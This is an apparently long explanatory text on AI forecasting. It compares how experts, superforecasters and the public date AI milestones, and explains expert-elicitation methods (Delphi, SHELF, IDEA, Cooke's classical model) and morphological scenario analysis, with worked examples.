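The four expert fields gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of fields on 68 forecasts and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. These results are hard to reconcile with the popular idea that economists are sceptical about AI and company staff enthusiastic. Field and colleagues did find a gap between university and company researchers, but their interviews dealt with a more extreme outcome than most of LEAP's questions.

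The public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts and more in 21 percent. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public thought it would assist with 10 percent. The median forecast for self-driving vehicles' share of ride-hailing trips that year was 20 percent among the experts, 12 percent among the public and 8 percent among the superforecasters. The superforecasters were otherwise close to the experts, with no significant difference in 69 percent of forecasts.

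Counts of significant differences exaggerate the contrast, because a comparison with 1,400 people can detect a small difference that a comparison between 76 computer scientists and 68 economists would miss. The size of the gap is more informative. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 percent of the time. The groups overlap so much that a panel of a dozen experts could easily expect slower progress than a dozen members of the public.

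Which group expects the most progress can also change. In 2025 the superforecasters usually expected slightly less progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by the survey of April and May 2026, the superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had, and on some questions they now expected faster progress than the experts did. The public's forecasts had hardly changed.

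### The 2026 timelines side by side

The next table shows the year by which the median respondent in each group thought each of four events had a 50% chance of happening. Each row covers one event, and each column covers one group. The AI researchers answered the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, and the other groups, all from LEAP, answered in April and May 2026.

| What has to happen | AI researchers | LEAP experts | LEAP superforecasters | LEAP public |
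|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI model succeeds at 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100 | – | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | – | – | – |
| Machines fully automate every occupation | 2098 | – | – | – |

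Forecasts vary more with the question than with the respondents. Experts and superforecasters differ by two or three years on the same question, and the public's forecast for software tasks is seven years later than the experts'. But the experts' forecasts for software tasks and AGI are 20 years apart, and the AI researchers' two answers differ by even more.

The condition attached to the AGI question makes its date look earlier than it is. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of a majority agreeing before 2100 that such a system exists at 80 percent. If it does happen, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the experts' medians as a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065.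 Without the condition, the chance by 2050 is lower:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The unconditional chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.50 / 0.80). Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines separate medians as if one person had given them all, but it suggests that the condition alone accounts for about seven years.

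The AI researchers' date for HLMI is then about 15 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Based on the definitions, HLMI should come later, since it includes physical work and LEAP's AGI does not. The researchers may be more optimistic than the LEAP panel, three-quarters of whom come from other groups, though LEAP found little difference between fields on its 2025 questions. The gap may also reflect LEAP's wording, which asked when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists. That agreement could come years after the technology.

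The 16 months between the surveys also complicate the comparison. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks the dates given by prominent forecasters. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A comparison of respondent groups needs the same wording, condition and month, and among the 2026 figures only the rows within LEAP meet that standard.

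Company leaders tend to give earlier dates than any of these groups. Murphy and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AGI might arrive in five to ten years. By AGI he meant a system with all human cognitive abilities, and he gave no probability, so his answer does not fit in the table. But statements like his reach many more people than survey medians do.

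### Whether people who enter AI are already optimists

AI Impacts has argued that experts' dates for human-level AI are too early because of who becomes an expert. People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make it their career, and people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. Their forecasts therefore reflect both what they have learned and the optimism they started with. On this account, experts would on average give earlier dates than randomly chosen people who had become equally well informed.

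Suppose that half of all students initially expect human-level AI in 2040 and the other half in 2080, for an average of 2060. If the optimists are three times as likely to enter the field, its new members expect it in 2050 on average. Suppose also that the evidence supports 2060 and that training moves everyone halfway towards that date. The field's average becomes 2055, five years too early. The bias would disappear if training moved everyone the whole way, and would stay at ten years if training had no effect. Its size depends on how strongly people's first opinions affect whether they enter the field, and on how much of those opinions survives training.

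AI Impacts estimated the size of the selection effect by comparing public predictions by different groups. The median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who was several decades more optimistic than people outside the field. AI Impacts treats these gaps as the most that selection could account for. The figure for outsiders is especially uncertain because the collection contained only six statements by them since 2000. AI Impacts also acknowledges that expertise could produce the same gaps, since AGI researchers might give early dates because they know something that others do not.

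Later surveys support the part of the argument about AGI. AGI specialists gave dates eight to ten years earlier than other respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the Prague conference showed a similar pattern. The claim about AI researchers in general has weaker support. LEAP's public expects slower progress than its experts, as the argument predicts, but Walsh's readers gave earlier dates than his AI authors. LEAP's economists gave much the same forecasts as its computer scientists, even though they did not choose a career in AI research. However, economists who study AI may also be self-selected.

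None of these comparisons can separate the effect of optimism from that of knowledge. A better test would be to collect students' forecasts before they chose a specialty and follow them for several years. If the future AI researchers already gave earlier dates than their classmates, that would confirm that the field attracts people who expect faster progress. Showing that this selection biases specialists' forecasts would take a further step, such as paying randomly chosen scientists from other fields to study AI in depth and then comparing their forecasts with the specialists'. If both groups gave the same dates, the specialists' initial optimism would not be distorting their forecasts.

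The first outcomes do not suggest that experts' dates are too early. Murphy and colleagues report that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament significantly underestimated AI progress by 2025. Selection could still have made the experts more optimistic, if a larger error in the opposite direction outweighed it. But adding two decades to every expert's date to correct for optimism would probably have made those forecasts worse. It is safer to limit how many respondents come from any one community and to publish each group's answers separately.

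### A panel of thirty

Suppose a government wants to know how much AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost businesses in the European Union in 2030, with and without a law that requires a licence for the most capable AI models. The question involves computer science, security, economics and policy, and 30 people could cover these fields as follows.

| Field | Seats | Who fills them | What they judge |
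|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 8 | Three authors of recent leading papers, three engineers from different AI companies, two independent testers of AI models | Which attacks AI could carry out or prevent by 2030 |
| Security | 8 | Three people who respond to attacks, three who look for software flaws, two who estimate losses for insurers | How attackers and defenders would use these abilities |
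| Economics | 5 | Three specialists in how firms adopt technology, two in the cost of crime | Which firms would be exposed and what they would lose |
| Policy and law | 5 | Two former regulators, two technology lawyers, one specialist in international enforcement | How far developers would obey the law or avoid it |
| Forecasting | 4 | People with strong records, at least two of them on questions about technology | Every part of the question |

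Security experts have as many seats as computer scientists because a new ability causes losses only once somebody uses it, and AI researchers have little experience of how criminals work. The forecasters are included to notice when specialists ignore past trends or give ranges that are too narrow. Four are enough to do that without outnumbering any specialist group.

The organiser should also set rules that apply across the fields. No employer should have more than two seats, and no more than six members should work for companies that develop AI. At least six members should have argued publicly that AI progress will be slow, and at least six that it will be fast. The organiser has to write these rules before collecting names, because it is tempting to adjust them later to fit the people who have already agreed to come.

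The organiser can find the first candidates through papers, company credits, published incident reports and court or regulatory records. Each person who accepts can then be asked to nominate someone competent who disagrees with them, which makes the nominees less likely to come from one circle of colleagues. Every nominee should meet the written requirements for the seat. Given Burgman and colleagues' results, fame should count for little among people who meet those requirements, and every member, however well known, should answer seed questions.

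A panel like this can draw on each field's knowledge, but it cannot measure how the fields differ. Five economists may disagree with eight computer scientists because of which five were chosen. The organiser should also expect some members to drop out. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23 percent between the first and the second, and at that rate a panel that needs 30 people in its second round should start with 39. The nine extra members should be spread across the fields in the same proportions as the rest of the panel, since losing three of the five economists would do more damage than losing three of the eight computer scientists.

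## Running a conventional expert panel

Once the thirty members of the panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks have been chosen, the organiser has to decide whether they may talk to each other, whether they must agree, and whether some answers should count for more than others. Four established protocols differ on these points: Delphi, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) and Cooke's classical model.

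The preparation is much the same for all of them. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, recommend a dry run in which one or two specialists try out the questions and point out ambiguities. Any of these specialists who have worked on the seed questions cannot sit on the panel. The panel members then receive a briefing and practise expressing their uncertainty. Before any discussion, each member answers privately and gives reasons, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person.

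Hanea and colleagues report that the usual advice is to have between four and ten experts. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can distort the result, and beyond about twelve, each new person adds very little. Thirty people are also too many for a useful conversation. The organiser could divide them by field into two groups of nine and two of six, with one of the four forecasters in each group.

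### Delphi

In a Delphi panel, the experts communicate only through the organiser. Suppose the security group has to estimate what AI-assisted attacks will cost European businesses in 2030. Each member sends the organiser a figure and the reasons for it. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary, which might show a median of 40 billion euros, with half of the answers between 15 and 90 billion, and the main arguments for high and low figures. Members can revise their answers in the next round. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the median and spread of the final answers.

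Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the founders of the method wanted a consensus, but many organisers no longer aim for one. They conclude that further rounds can improve accuracy but do not always. Improvement seems more likely when the summary contains reasons as well as numbers.

Misunderstandings are hard to clear up in written exchanges. Two experts who mean different things by "AI-assisted" may complete every round without noticing the difference. A European plant-health study that tried to collect probability distributions by Delphi ran into long delays, possibly because the experts could not talk to each other or to the facilitator.

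### SHELF and IDEA

SHELF also begins with private answers, but the experts then see each other's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and try to agree on one probability distribution for the group. If they can't agree, later versions of the protocol allow an average of the opposing views. SHELF doesn't calculate a weight for each expert, because the people with the best arguments should already have the most influence on the discussion.

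This makes the result hard to check. Another team could not reproduce the conversation, and no one can work out what the group would have agreed on if one member had been absent. Hanea and colleagues know of no test of SHELF's accuracy before 2020. In the test that year, the group's joint judgement was better than its members' first estimates, but the group had only three members.

Organisers who use IDEA keep the discussion but do not ask for agreement. The procedure has four steps:

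1. The experts investigate the question and answer it alone.
2. They see each other's answers and discuss them, in person or online, while a facilitator encourages them to compare evidence and clear up differences in wording.
3. They make a second estimate, which the other members do not see.
4. The organiser aggregates the second estimates mathematically, with equal weights or with weights that depend on seed questions.

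When experts estimate the probability of an event, they give a lower and an upper bound before their best estimate. If they gave the best estimate first, they might anchor on it and set the bounds too close to it.

Hanea, Burgman and colleagues tested IDEA in the US intelligence tournament that also produced the first superforecasters. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten answered questions from a set of 155, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most of those who changed their answers after discussion moved towards what eventually happened, and their ranges generally became narrower. Participants who posted more comments and links had better Brier scores, but people who know more may also have more to post. No comparison group answered twice without a discussion in between, so reconsidering alone could explain the improvement.

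### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's model depends on testing the experts. A typical study opens with a meeting at which they discuss the issues, learn how the scoring works and practise on about five seed questions. After that, they do not see each other's answers. An analyst interviews each expert separately for no more than half a day, because people tire after about two hours (Cooke and Goossens, *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*). In a single round, the expert gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the seed questions and for the quantities being studied. The analyst scores the seed answers, turns the scores into weights and applies the weights to the other answers.

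Members agree in advance that the method is a fair way to represent the group, but they do not have to adopt the result as their own opinion. Anyone who objects afterwards has to name a scientific requirement that the method violates. Cooke and Goossens report that the experts overwhelmingly support being scored, although clients often fear they will refuse. The published report names the experts but does not reveal who gave which answer. Most of the studies took one to three months of one person's work.

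| | Delphi | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the experts talk about their answers? | Only in writing, through the organiser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must they agree? | Originally the aim, now often not | Yes, if they can | No | Only on the method |
| Do they answer again? | Yes, in each round | Yes, jointly | Yes, privately | No |
| How does the organiser combine the answers? | With a summary such as the median | The group does it by discussion | With equal or performance weights | With performance weights |

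### From percentiles to weights

An expert's three percentiles divide the possible values of a quantity into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. The analyst compares these expected shares, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), with the shares s that occur on the seed questions. The relative information measures how far apart they are:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

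It is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. Suppose that an expert is perfectly calibrated and that the N seed questions are independent. Then 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge whether counts differ from expectation by more than chance. The calibration score is a tail probability of that distribution:

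Calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

It is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Take ten seed questions. For an expert called Dora, the numbers of true values in the four intervals are 0, 5, 4 and 1. The empty interval contributes nothing, so

I = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.075

Multiplying by 20 gives 1.5. A chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1.5 about 68 percent of the time, so Dora's calibration score is 0.68. Her colleague Emil has counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside his 90 percent ranges. For him, I is 0.75, the product is 15, and the score is about 0.002.

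The information score rewards narrow ranges, which the calibration score does not. For each question, the analyst sets out a full range of values, from the lowest 5th percentile to the highest 95th percentile that any expert gave, plus 10 percent at each end. On seed questions, the range must also include the true value. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to 100. If rₖ is the share of this range that each of the expert's intervals covers, then

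Information = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

An expert who gives percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 percent divides the range into shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and scores 0.55. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 percent score 1.15. Percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 percent also score 1.15, even though they span 60 points rather than 20, because they put 45 percent of the probability between 15 and 17. The analyst averages the scores over all the seed questions.

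An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, unless calibration is below a cut-off, in which case the weight is zero. The next table adds a third expert, Fatima, and uses a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 45 percent |
| Emil | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0 |
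| Fatima | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 55 percent |

Emil's narrow ranges do not help him, since even without the cut-off he would get only about a quarter of one percent of the weight. Calibration usually dominates information because the best and worst calibration scores in a panel commonly differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, whereas the information scores of 322 experts in earlier studies all lay between 0.25 and 3.81. Information matters mainly among acceptably calibrated experts, and here it puts Fatima ahead of Dora.

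Analysts usually try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, rather than fixing it at 0.05, and keep the one that gives the combined answer its best score on the seed questions. With many seed questions, experts can expect their highest weight only by stating their true beliefs. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions.

Ten seed questions are too few for fine distinctions in calibration. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because an interval cannot contain half a true value. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave the same answers, except that one had four medians exactly equal to the true values. This lowered her score from 0.83 to 0.39, because the model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to use the scores only to separate acceptable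 from poor calibration, commonly at 0.05, and to ignore differences among good scores. The experts' weights, however, depend on the exact score.

### What the Delft database shows

Delft University of Technology keeps a database of studies that used Cooke's model. Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 panels on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and bacteria in chicken meat. They compared the performance-weighted answer with an equally weighted one and with the best single expert, scoring each by its calibration multiplied by its information. Performance weighting beat both alternatives in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert and so matched that expert's score. Equal weighting came first in one panel and the best expert in two.

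Most individual experts were poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane found that 73 percent of the 322 experts in the older studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Only 6.7 percent of the combined answers from 74 studies, including the equally weighted ones, scored that low. Combining experts therefore seems to matter more for calibration than how the analyst weights them. Of the 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 32, equal weights did in 5, and there was no clear difference in the other 26. The advantage of performance weights was much more consistent for information scores.

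All of these comparisons favour performance weighting, because the analysts judged the combined answers on the same seed questions that had determined the weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, also measured how close the combined answers came to the true values in 49 later studies. Their baseline was the simplest method, an equally weighted average of the experts' medians. They describe the other methods as 58, 43 and 29 percent better. These percentages are how much larger the baseline's typical error was than each method's, so "58 percent better" means a 37 percent reduction in error.

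| Method | Reported improvement on the baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the performance-weighted distribution | 58 percent | 37 percent |
| Performance-weighted average of medians | 43 percent | 30 percent |
| Median of the equally weighted distribution | 29 percent | 22 percent |

The last row shows that part of the gain comes from averaging whole distributions, which an analyst can do without testing anyone. Performance weights reduced the error by about 18 percent compared with that method (1 − 1.29/1.58). That is still useful, but the 58 percent figure overstates what the seed questions contribute. These comparisons, too, appear to use the questions that determined the weights.

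### Whether the advantage holds on new questions

The ideal test would compare the weighted answers with the true values of the quantities being studied. This is seldom possible, because people turn to experts when they cannot measure those quantities. Cooke and Goossens describe an exception, in which five employees of a property investor forecast rents and the analysts checked the results a year later. Across all the questions, the performance-weighted answer had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equally weighted answer only 0.06. Yet the equally weighted medians were slightly closer to the actual rents, so a client who wanted a single figure would have preferred them, even though the performance-weighted answer gave a better idea of how wrong the forecast might be.

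Without real outcomes, analysts split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest for testing. Ten questions can be split into eight for setting weights and two for testing in 45 ways. Cooke and colleagues averaged the results over all such splits in each of the 49 studies, and performance weights had the higher combined score in 42. If the two methods were equally good and the studies independent, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in five million tries.

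Equal weights scored higher on calibration, however, averaging 0.54 on the test questions compared with 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights had the higher combined score because they produced narrower ranges, which that score rewards. An organiser whose main fear is overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights.

Bolger and Rowe, two critics of the model, argue that differences between experts are too hard to measure reliably to be a basis for weights. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, illustrates the problem. Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the analysts left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the method in general but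 not the particular weights in any one study.

They answer the critics with a different test, which shuffles the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were only luck, the shuffled panels should look much like the real one. In 20 of the 49 studies, the experts' average calibration was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging uncertainty, though rejecting luck as the explanation would be a mistake in an estimated fifth of panels.

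An organiser may believe that experts differ and still weight them equally, because ten questions cannot show reliably who is better. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that evidence that experts differ also refutes equal weighting, which they think assumes that experts do not differ. In the IDEA tournament, groups made up of the previous year's best forecasters outperformed the other groups every year, and performance weights slightly improved the results of one such group, but neither difference was statistically significant. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the resulting answer is acceptably calibrated. The organiser can calculate the answer with equal weights and with performance weights, and publish both results if they differ.

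### Panels dominated by one school

None of the four protocols can compensate for people who were never invited. If four of five members expect rapid progress in AI, the median in a Delphi study will reflect their view, and the fifth member will have a hard time defending a different one in a SHELF discussion. Performance weights may not help either. Researchers who expect fast progress and those who expect slow progress might predict next month's benchmark scores equally well and still disagree completely about 2040. In that case, answers to the seed questions give no reason to trust one school over the other.

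The fair balance of a panel depends on its purpose. If the aim is to represent a profession, an expert whose view is rare in that profession should get little weight. Cooke and Goossens quote guidance from the US nuclear regulator on earthquake risk, which suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. By the same reasoning, the only sceptic on a panel should get a weight of one half if half the profession shares the sceptic's view. The organiser needs some kind of survey to know these proportions. If the aim is a result that opposing interests will accept, each interest needs the same number of seats. A large set of European and American studies of nuclear accidents followed this principle. Cooke's own aim is to weight experts by their performance on the seed questions.

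The recruitment rules for the cyberattack panel already provide for several experts from each school. When the schools remain far apart, Morgan prefers to show the decision-maker their separate estimates instead of one combined figure. Sarma and colleagues likewise think organisers of AI forecasts should bring out disagreement and make clear whether it concerns facts, theories or values. A Delphi or SHELF panel that pushes for consensus can hide this information.

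### Pressure to conform

People may move towards the group's answer because it seems safe, without having learned anything. Anonymity protects Delphi participants from pressure from powerful colleagues, but they still see the median and may treat it as the correct answer. The organiser can make this less likely by returning the reasons for high and low answers with the figures, and can make it visible by publishing the first-round answers beside the final ones. If the spread halves and nobody has mentioned new evidence, the agreement deserves little trust.

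Members of an IDEA group know who holds which view, but they give their final answers in private, so they have no reason to pretend to agree. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that participants' answers were about as statistically dependent after discussion as before. Other IDEA data suggest that experts change their first answers only when they hear a good reason. These findings are encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from volunteers in a forecasting tournament who had little to lose. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues do not know whether discussion works as well among people who compete for status or guard information, both of which an AI company's employee on the cyberattack panel may do.

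### The influence of one expert

In a small, divided panel, the result can depend on one person. Suppose five experts estimate losses of 10, 20, 30, 80 and 90 billion euros. The median is 30 billion. If the expert who estimated 10 billion drops out, the median rises to 55 billion, a figure between the two camps that neither believes.

Performance weights can make this worse by concentrating influence in a few experts. In the study of rents, one portfolio manager received all the weight. Removing him changed the combined forecast by about as much as the most unusual expert's forecast differed from the group's average. Leaving out a single seed question changed the forecast considerably in 8 of 16 cases.

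An expert with zero weight can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the range of possible values. Hanea and Nane illustrate this with an earlier study of ice sheets that gave weight to only two experts. Removing either of them hardly changed the calibration score, but removing a third expert, who had zero weight, reduced it from 0.7 to 0.3. Both scores are good by Hanea and Nane's own standard, however, so the drop may mean little.

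The remedy is a leave-one-out check, in which the analyst repeats the calculation without each expert and each seed question in turn and reports how much the main results change. This works for every protocol except SHELF, because its agreed group answer cannot be recalculated. A large change is a reason for the client not to rely on a single figure, though it does not show which answer is right. The check does not help when every expert is wrong. In a study of how radioactive substances move through soil, all four experts and every combination of their answers scored about 0.0001 for calibration. Cooke and Goossens could find no better explanation than the small number of experts and bad luck.

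### Finding seed questions

The best seed questions are about the same subject as the study and have answers that nobody knows yet but that will be available soon. Questions about the past can also work if the experts have not seen the answers, for example because the answers are in a confidential report. The next table applies Hanea and Nane's classification to the cyberattack panel.

| | Answer appears after the interviews | Answer exists, but the experts do not know it |
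|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Losses from AI-assisted attacks in the next annual report of a national agency (best) | Losses from such attacks in an insurer's unpublished figures (acceptable) |
| Neighbouring subject | Number of serious software flaws that researchers disclose in the next six months (acceptable) | Last year's losses from ordinary online fraud in a small country (last resort) |

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 if the panel has a full day and no more than 35 other questions. The seed questions should have the same format as the others, since someone who is good at giving percentiles may not be good at a different task. They should also require judgement rather than memory. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable, because studies suggest that success on them does not predict success in an expert's own field.

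A question on the right subject can still be a poor test of expertise. For a study of space debris, analysts asked experts how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts did not know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random. Good scores can also be misleading. Traders who forecast the next day's opening value of the Amsterdam stock exchange had a very good calibration score of 0.95, but their forecasts were no better than a prediction based on historical averages.

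A study that covers several disciplines needs either seed questions from each one or a separate panel for each. An economist who fails a test on software flaws may still be the best judge of how firms will respond to attacks. A variant of Cooke's model partly deals with this by recalculating the weights for every question, so that an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar subject counts for less there. This method depends on experts recognising the limits of their knowledge. The recalculated weights had a better combined score than fixed ones in only 41 percent of 74 studies.

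Hardly any suitable seed questions exist for long-range questions about AI, because nobody knows whether people who predict next quarter's benchmark scores or company revenues well can also predict human-level AI. Cooke and Goossens say that without relevant seed questions, the analyst has to give up performance weighting and aim only to represent the profession or the interested parties. A panel on the distant future of AI therefore has to use equal weights or report each school separately, whereas a panel on cyberattack losses in 2030 can at least use seed questions to identify the members whose ranges are far too narrow.

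### A Delphi study of AI risks

In a 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues applied Delphi to AI with 272 participants, far more than could hold a discussion. The large number made it less likely that one outspoken person or a single missing expert would change the result.

An analyst cannot easily interview 272 people, explore their reasoning or check whether they all understood a question in the same way. Cooke and colleagues advise against measuring uncertainty by sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts, and want a sharp distinction between such surveys and structured expert judgement. A large Delphi study falls between the two, because participants can reconsider their answers, but only in response to a written summary. Holding three rounds does not protect against a mistake that most of the participants share.

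The study's questions about catastrophes will provide little feedback on the accuracy of the forecasts. If AI systems with dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by the end of 2030, that will be consistent with both the average estimate of 21.5 percent and an estimate of 1 percent. A future round could add questions about more frequent events, such as how many AI-related incidents of a certain type a public database will record within six months. The organisers could then compare the risk estimates of participants who answered these well with those of everyone else. With 272 people, even a rough test of forecasting skill would leave enough in each group for a comparison.

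## Building a morphological model

An organiser who has no seed questions to test whose long-range numbers to trust can ask experts which developments could occur together, which is easier to answer. General morphological analysis (GMA) builds complete scenarios from the answers. Zwicky wanted a method for problems that mix technical, political, psychological and ethical factors. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015), in *Applications of GMA*, quote his opinion that such a task is "beyond the power of ordinary scientific, technical and managerial experts".

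### From a problem to a set of scenarios

Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes Zwicky's procedure in five steps:

1. State the problem as exactly as possible.
2. Split it into dimensions and list the conditions that each could take.
3. Set these out in a table, the morphological box, which contains every possible configuration.
4. Remove the configurations that are inconsistent.
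5. Examine the rest and select the ones to use.

Johansen, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, used the method to find out what kinds of threat Norway's armed forces should plan for. A small group of specialists chose four dimensions: who might threaten Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means. For each dimension they fixed the two extremes and filled in the conditions between them. The actors, for example, ranged from a state to a single individual, with businesses and networks in between. The conditions in a dimension should cover every possibility and overlap as little as possible.

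The four dimensions had 4, 4, 8 and 6 conditions, which makes 768 configurations. In the cross-consistency assessment, the group judged 176 pairs of conditions rather than every configuration. This left 12 configurations, which Johansen sorted into six classes, from strategic attack to ordinary peacetime operations by foreign forces.

In one of its 176 judgements, the group decided that no state could take control of all Norwegian territory, because Russia was the only candidate and NATO would have time to organise a defence. The group also assumed that nobody could overthrow the government without controlling the whole country, so this judgement removed every scenario with regime change. Johansen recommends GMA partly because other scenario methods tend to miss rare and extreme events, yet a single debatable judgement removed the most extreme goal on his group's list. The judgement is at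 least on record, so a critic can reverse it and see which scenarios return. Johansen advises analysts to run such checks themselves.

### Reasons for ruling out a pair

Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society has done much to develop the method since Zwicky. His *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015) separates logical, empirical and normative reasons for calling two conditions incompatible.

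Two conditions are logically inconsistent when their meanings contradict each other. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, "only largest cities" contradicted the condition that everyone should get shelter of the same quality. The conditions belonged to different dimensions, one taken from a feasibility study and the other from a government programme, so the contradiction was worth knowing about in itself.

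Empirical inconsistencies depend on knowledge of the world. A group in Japan modelling disaster policy ruled out combining "earthquake" with "prevent the hazard from occurring", because nobody can stop earthquakes yet. Such judgements can go out of date, and in a model of AI they may do so within a year or two.

Two conditions are normatively inconsistent if they could coexist but should not. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, said a rescue service could easily receive specialised equipment without the training to use it, but that this would be bad policy. Ritchey also includes ethical objections, such as those to assessing pupils' moral values for certain purposes.

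Normative exclusions are useful for designing a policy but wrong for exploring what might happen. Few people may want advanced AI to arrive without international control, but a group that deletes this combination because it is undesirable loses a future that governments may need to prepare for. A group working on forecasts should therefore delete pairs only for logical or empirical reasons, and it should write down each reason during the session. Ritchey warns that people soon forget or confuse their reasons.

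Ritchey also allows a middle grade for pairs that are possible but unlikely or problematic. Zwicky worked by hand and used only "possible" and "impossible". Software made more grades practical in the mid-1990s, though Ritchey cautions against making finer distinctions than the group's knowledge supports. He wants an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem, and he keeps senior managers out of the sessions because they tend to dominate.

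### A small model of AI futures

Suppose a group wants to know how human-level AI might arrive and spread. It chooses three dimensions:

- **Speed of progress:** slow or fast
- **Arrival:** within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, or in over 40 years
- **Diffusion:** one developer, a few developers, or decentralised

There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 configurations and (2 × 3) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 3) = 21 pairs of values. The group rules out two of the pairs for empirical reasons. It thinks fast progress would not take over 40 years to reach human level, and would leave the leaders too far ahead for the technology to become decentralised.

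Each excluded pair appears in three configurations. One configuration (fast, over 40 years, decentralised) contains both pairs, so the group deletes 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 configurations and keeps 13. The table shows which patterns of diffusion remain possible.

| | Within 20 years | 20 to 40 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | One, a few, decentralised | One, a few, decentralised | One, a few, decentralised |
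| Fast | One, a few | One, a few | None |

The assessment also tests whether the wording is clear. One member of the group may take "fast" to mean the pace of progress from today, while another takes it to mean a sudden jump once AI gets close to human level, which could happen in 50 years. With the second meaning, "fast" and "over 40 years" are compatible, and 15 configurations remain instead of 13. Ritchey calls the assessment a "garbage detector" because a first attempt usually exposes vague concepts like this one. The group then has to redefine the dimension and judge its pairs again.

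Beginners often exclude too many pairs. For example, someone might argue that arrival within 20 years requires fast progress, that fast progress prevents decentralisation, and that "within 20 years" and "decentralised" are therefore incompatible. Excluding that pair would also remove the configuration in which slow progress leads to decentralised AI within 20 years, although the argument does not apply to it. Ritchey recommends asking, for every two dimensions, whether one directly constrains the other. Here arrival and diffusion are connected only through speed, so the group should not exclude any of their nine pairs.

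The conditions can also be too detailed. "One developer" and "a few developers" received the same judgement in every pair, which Ritchey treats as a sign that the group could merge them. The group might still keep them separate if a regulator would act differently in the two cases.

### From 18 configurations to 15 million

If the dimensions have v₁, v₂, … vₙ conditions, then

Configurations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

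Pairs = the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two dimensions i and j

The number of configurations grows much faster than the number of pairs. With four dimensions of four conditions and ten of three, the number of configurations is

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544

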